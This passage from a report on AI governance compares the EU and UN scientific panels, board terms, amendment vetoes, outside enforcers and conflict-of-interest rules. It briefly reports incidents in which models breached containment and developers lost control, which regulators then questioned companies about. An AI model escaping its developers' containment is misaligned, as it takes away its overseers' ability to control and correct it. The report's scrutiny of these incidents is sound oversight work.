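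A duty to consult requires the organisation to ask before it acts. Axon promised to do this for any product that raised ethical concerns, but broke the promise when it announced its drones for schools. Meta has a different duty, to answer the Oversight Board's recommendations within 60 days, and this has mostly worked. Meta's deadline is easier to check than Axon's promise, because a company can argue about whether a product raises ethical concerns. A stronger duty to consult would list the triggers in advance, such as any weapon or any model above a stated level of capability, and set a minimum wait before an announcement. Anthropic already uses such triggers for the advance notice it must give its trust. The drawback is delay, which matters most in an emergency, when a company may have good reason to act first.

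### Who can change or enforce the rules

High thresholds for amendment are meant to stop an organisation from rewriting the rules when it dislikes a decision. The Oversight Board can veto some reductions in its power, and Anthropic's trust can veto the conversion of its special share. Nobody is known to have tried to overcome either veto, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

The effect of a voting threshold also depends on who has the votes, as the founders' control of Anthropic's general vote shows. High thresholds also make mistakes harder to fix, and the drafters of a new kind of body will make some. A rule could therefore require a lower majority for changes that increase the body's independence than for changes that reduce it. People would disagree about which changes do which, so an outsider would have to decide.

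An outside enforcer can hold the organisation to its own rules. OpenAI has the most active enforcers, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who set conditions for its restructuring and are now investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The deadline for the extra director worked partly because these officials could object if OpenAI missed it. At Anthropic, by contrast, the company and some of its shareholders hold the known rights to enforce the trust agreement.

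Relying on enforcers also has drawbacks. An attorney general is a politician with other priorities, and a successor may be less interested in enforcement. Courts are more predictable but slow. Felten's remaining time on the privacy board ran out while judges were still considering whether his dismissal was legal.

### The EU's scientific panel

Two new expert panels show which of these lessons governments have used. The European Union's panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows at most 60 experts, whom the Commission selects after an open call. Each country in the European Economic Area gets one to three seats if it has suitable applicants, and nationals of the area's countries must together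 make up at least four-fifths of the panel. The Commission now lists 60 members, 11 of them from outside the area.

Members serve two years and can be reappointed, with no stated limit. The terms run together, so the Commission could replace all 60 members at once in 2028. This body handles vacancies better than most of the seven, because qualified applicants who missed a seat go on a reserve list. When the Commission dismisses an expert, it appoints a replacement for the rest of the term, normally from that list, though the rules set no deadline for doing so.

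Experts can be dismissed mainly for breaching the rules on independence and confidentiality. During their terms, they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their own interests and any relevant interests of close family members, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The rules contain no cooling-off period, so an expert could join an AI company the day after leaving.

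A majority of the panel's members, 31 if every seat is filled, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. The office must deal with it within two weeks but may decide to do nothing. An expert leading one of the panel's tasks can also ask the office to demand information from a company if a third of the members support the request.

After consulting the chair, the Commission chooses who works on each task it gives the panel. It could keep a critical member away from sensitive work without dismissing them. Members have some protection because they may start preparing an alert on their own initiative.

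The experts on the AI Act scientific panel joined in June 2026 and held a special meeting in October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. They then contributed to the questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment and explain what they had changed since. OpenAI's committee may have asked similar questions, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

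### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations panel has 40 members and no power over companies. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for an annual summary report and shorter briefs on non-military AI. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the UN's *FAQ*, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Members are unpaid, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*.

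Having so many governments appoint the panel gives it broad support, but it also made the panel's membership a diplomatic issue. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Ukraine abstained and raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

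All 40 members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The resolution has no rule for staggering terms, removing a member or filling a vacancy. If several members resigned, the Assembly might have to negotiate and vote on every replacement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text.

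The panel's conflict rules are also looser than the EU's. Candidates must disclose their interests when nominated and keep doing so after appointment, but the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish what they disclose. It also doesn't exclude people who work for AI companies, and four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, by the Council on Foreign Relations' count. Such members may understand current systems better than an outside academic does, which is a reason to include some of them, but their jobs are also a reason to publish their financial interests.

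Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised the panel for not saying how much its donors gave or on what conditions. The panel had named the donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues also found no published declarations of interests from individual members. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' interests, while the main UN climate panel has a committee review its experts' interests in confidence. Tucker and colleagues wanted members' interests published in full and a standing committee that could tell members to sit out a decision. They stressed that the lack of disclosure was not evidence of capture.

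They also thought the report's emphasis on the most advanced models and catastrophic risks matched the research interests of some prominent members. This would be an example of membership shaping a body's working mandate from the beginning, with no change of members at all. But the subject was also a reasonable choice in a year of serious incidents, and the panel had not explained how it chose its topics. (Dignum had served on the earlier UN advisory group that recommended creating the panel.)

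In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. A tie to a donor is weaker than a stake in a company. Readers could judge how much these ties matter if the UN published the declarations it already collects.

The two panels also draw on a small group of people. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, co-chairs the UN panel and belongs to the EU's. Miles Brundage, another member of the EU panel, was among the nine who resigned from Axon's board. Such people bring useful experience from one body to the next, but panels that share members are a less independent check on each other, even though their rules are separate.

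### When steadiness protects the wrong people

The main objection to all these safeguards is that they protect bad members as well as good ones. If a company fills a seven-member board with its friends and makes them hard to remove, a reformer who appoints one person a year will need three to four years to outvote them. The reformer can't remove them for cause, because being friendly with the company is not misconduct.

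Partial renewal is a reasonable compromise. Suppose a body has nine members who each serve a single six-year term, with three terms ending every two years. The body replaces a third of its members at a time, so newcomers always work with people who remember earlier decisions. To start the cycle, the founders can draw lots for first terms of two, four or six years. Meta's board never staggered its ordinary members' terms in this way, so it faces losing 15 founding members in 2029.

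Replacing members won't end capture if the captured members choose their successors. An outside institution, such as a court or a public university, could appoint three of the nine members. Those three could not outvote the other six, but they could ask for figures nobody else had requested and publish a dissent. The company would probably regard them as intruders and share less with the whole body, so the body would also need a firm right to information.

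Review dates let people correct the rules, but their effect depends on what happens if nobody acts. If a body ends unless someone renews it, its opponents can win by doing nothing, whereas they have to make their case in public if it continues unless someone closes it. Under the UN panel's resolution, the General Assembly "may" decide in 2027, more than a year before the members' terms end, whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. The resolution does not specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision.

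How stable a body's membership needs to be depends on who appoints the members. Two-year terms would be alarming on a board appointed by an AI company, because the company could drop its critics every two years. They are less worrying on the EU's panel because the Commission is supposed to police the companies, although a Commission eager to attract AI investment might also want to drop the companies' critics.
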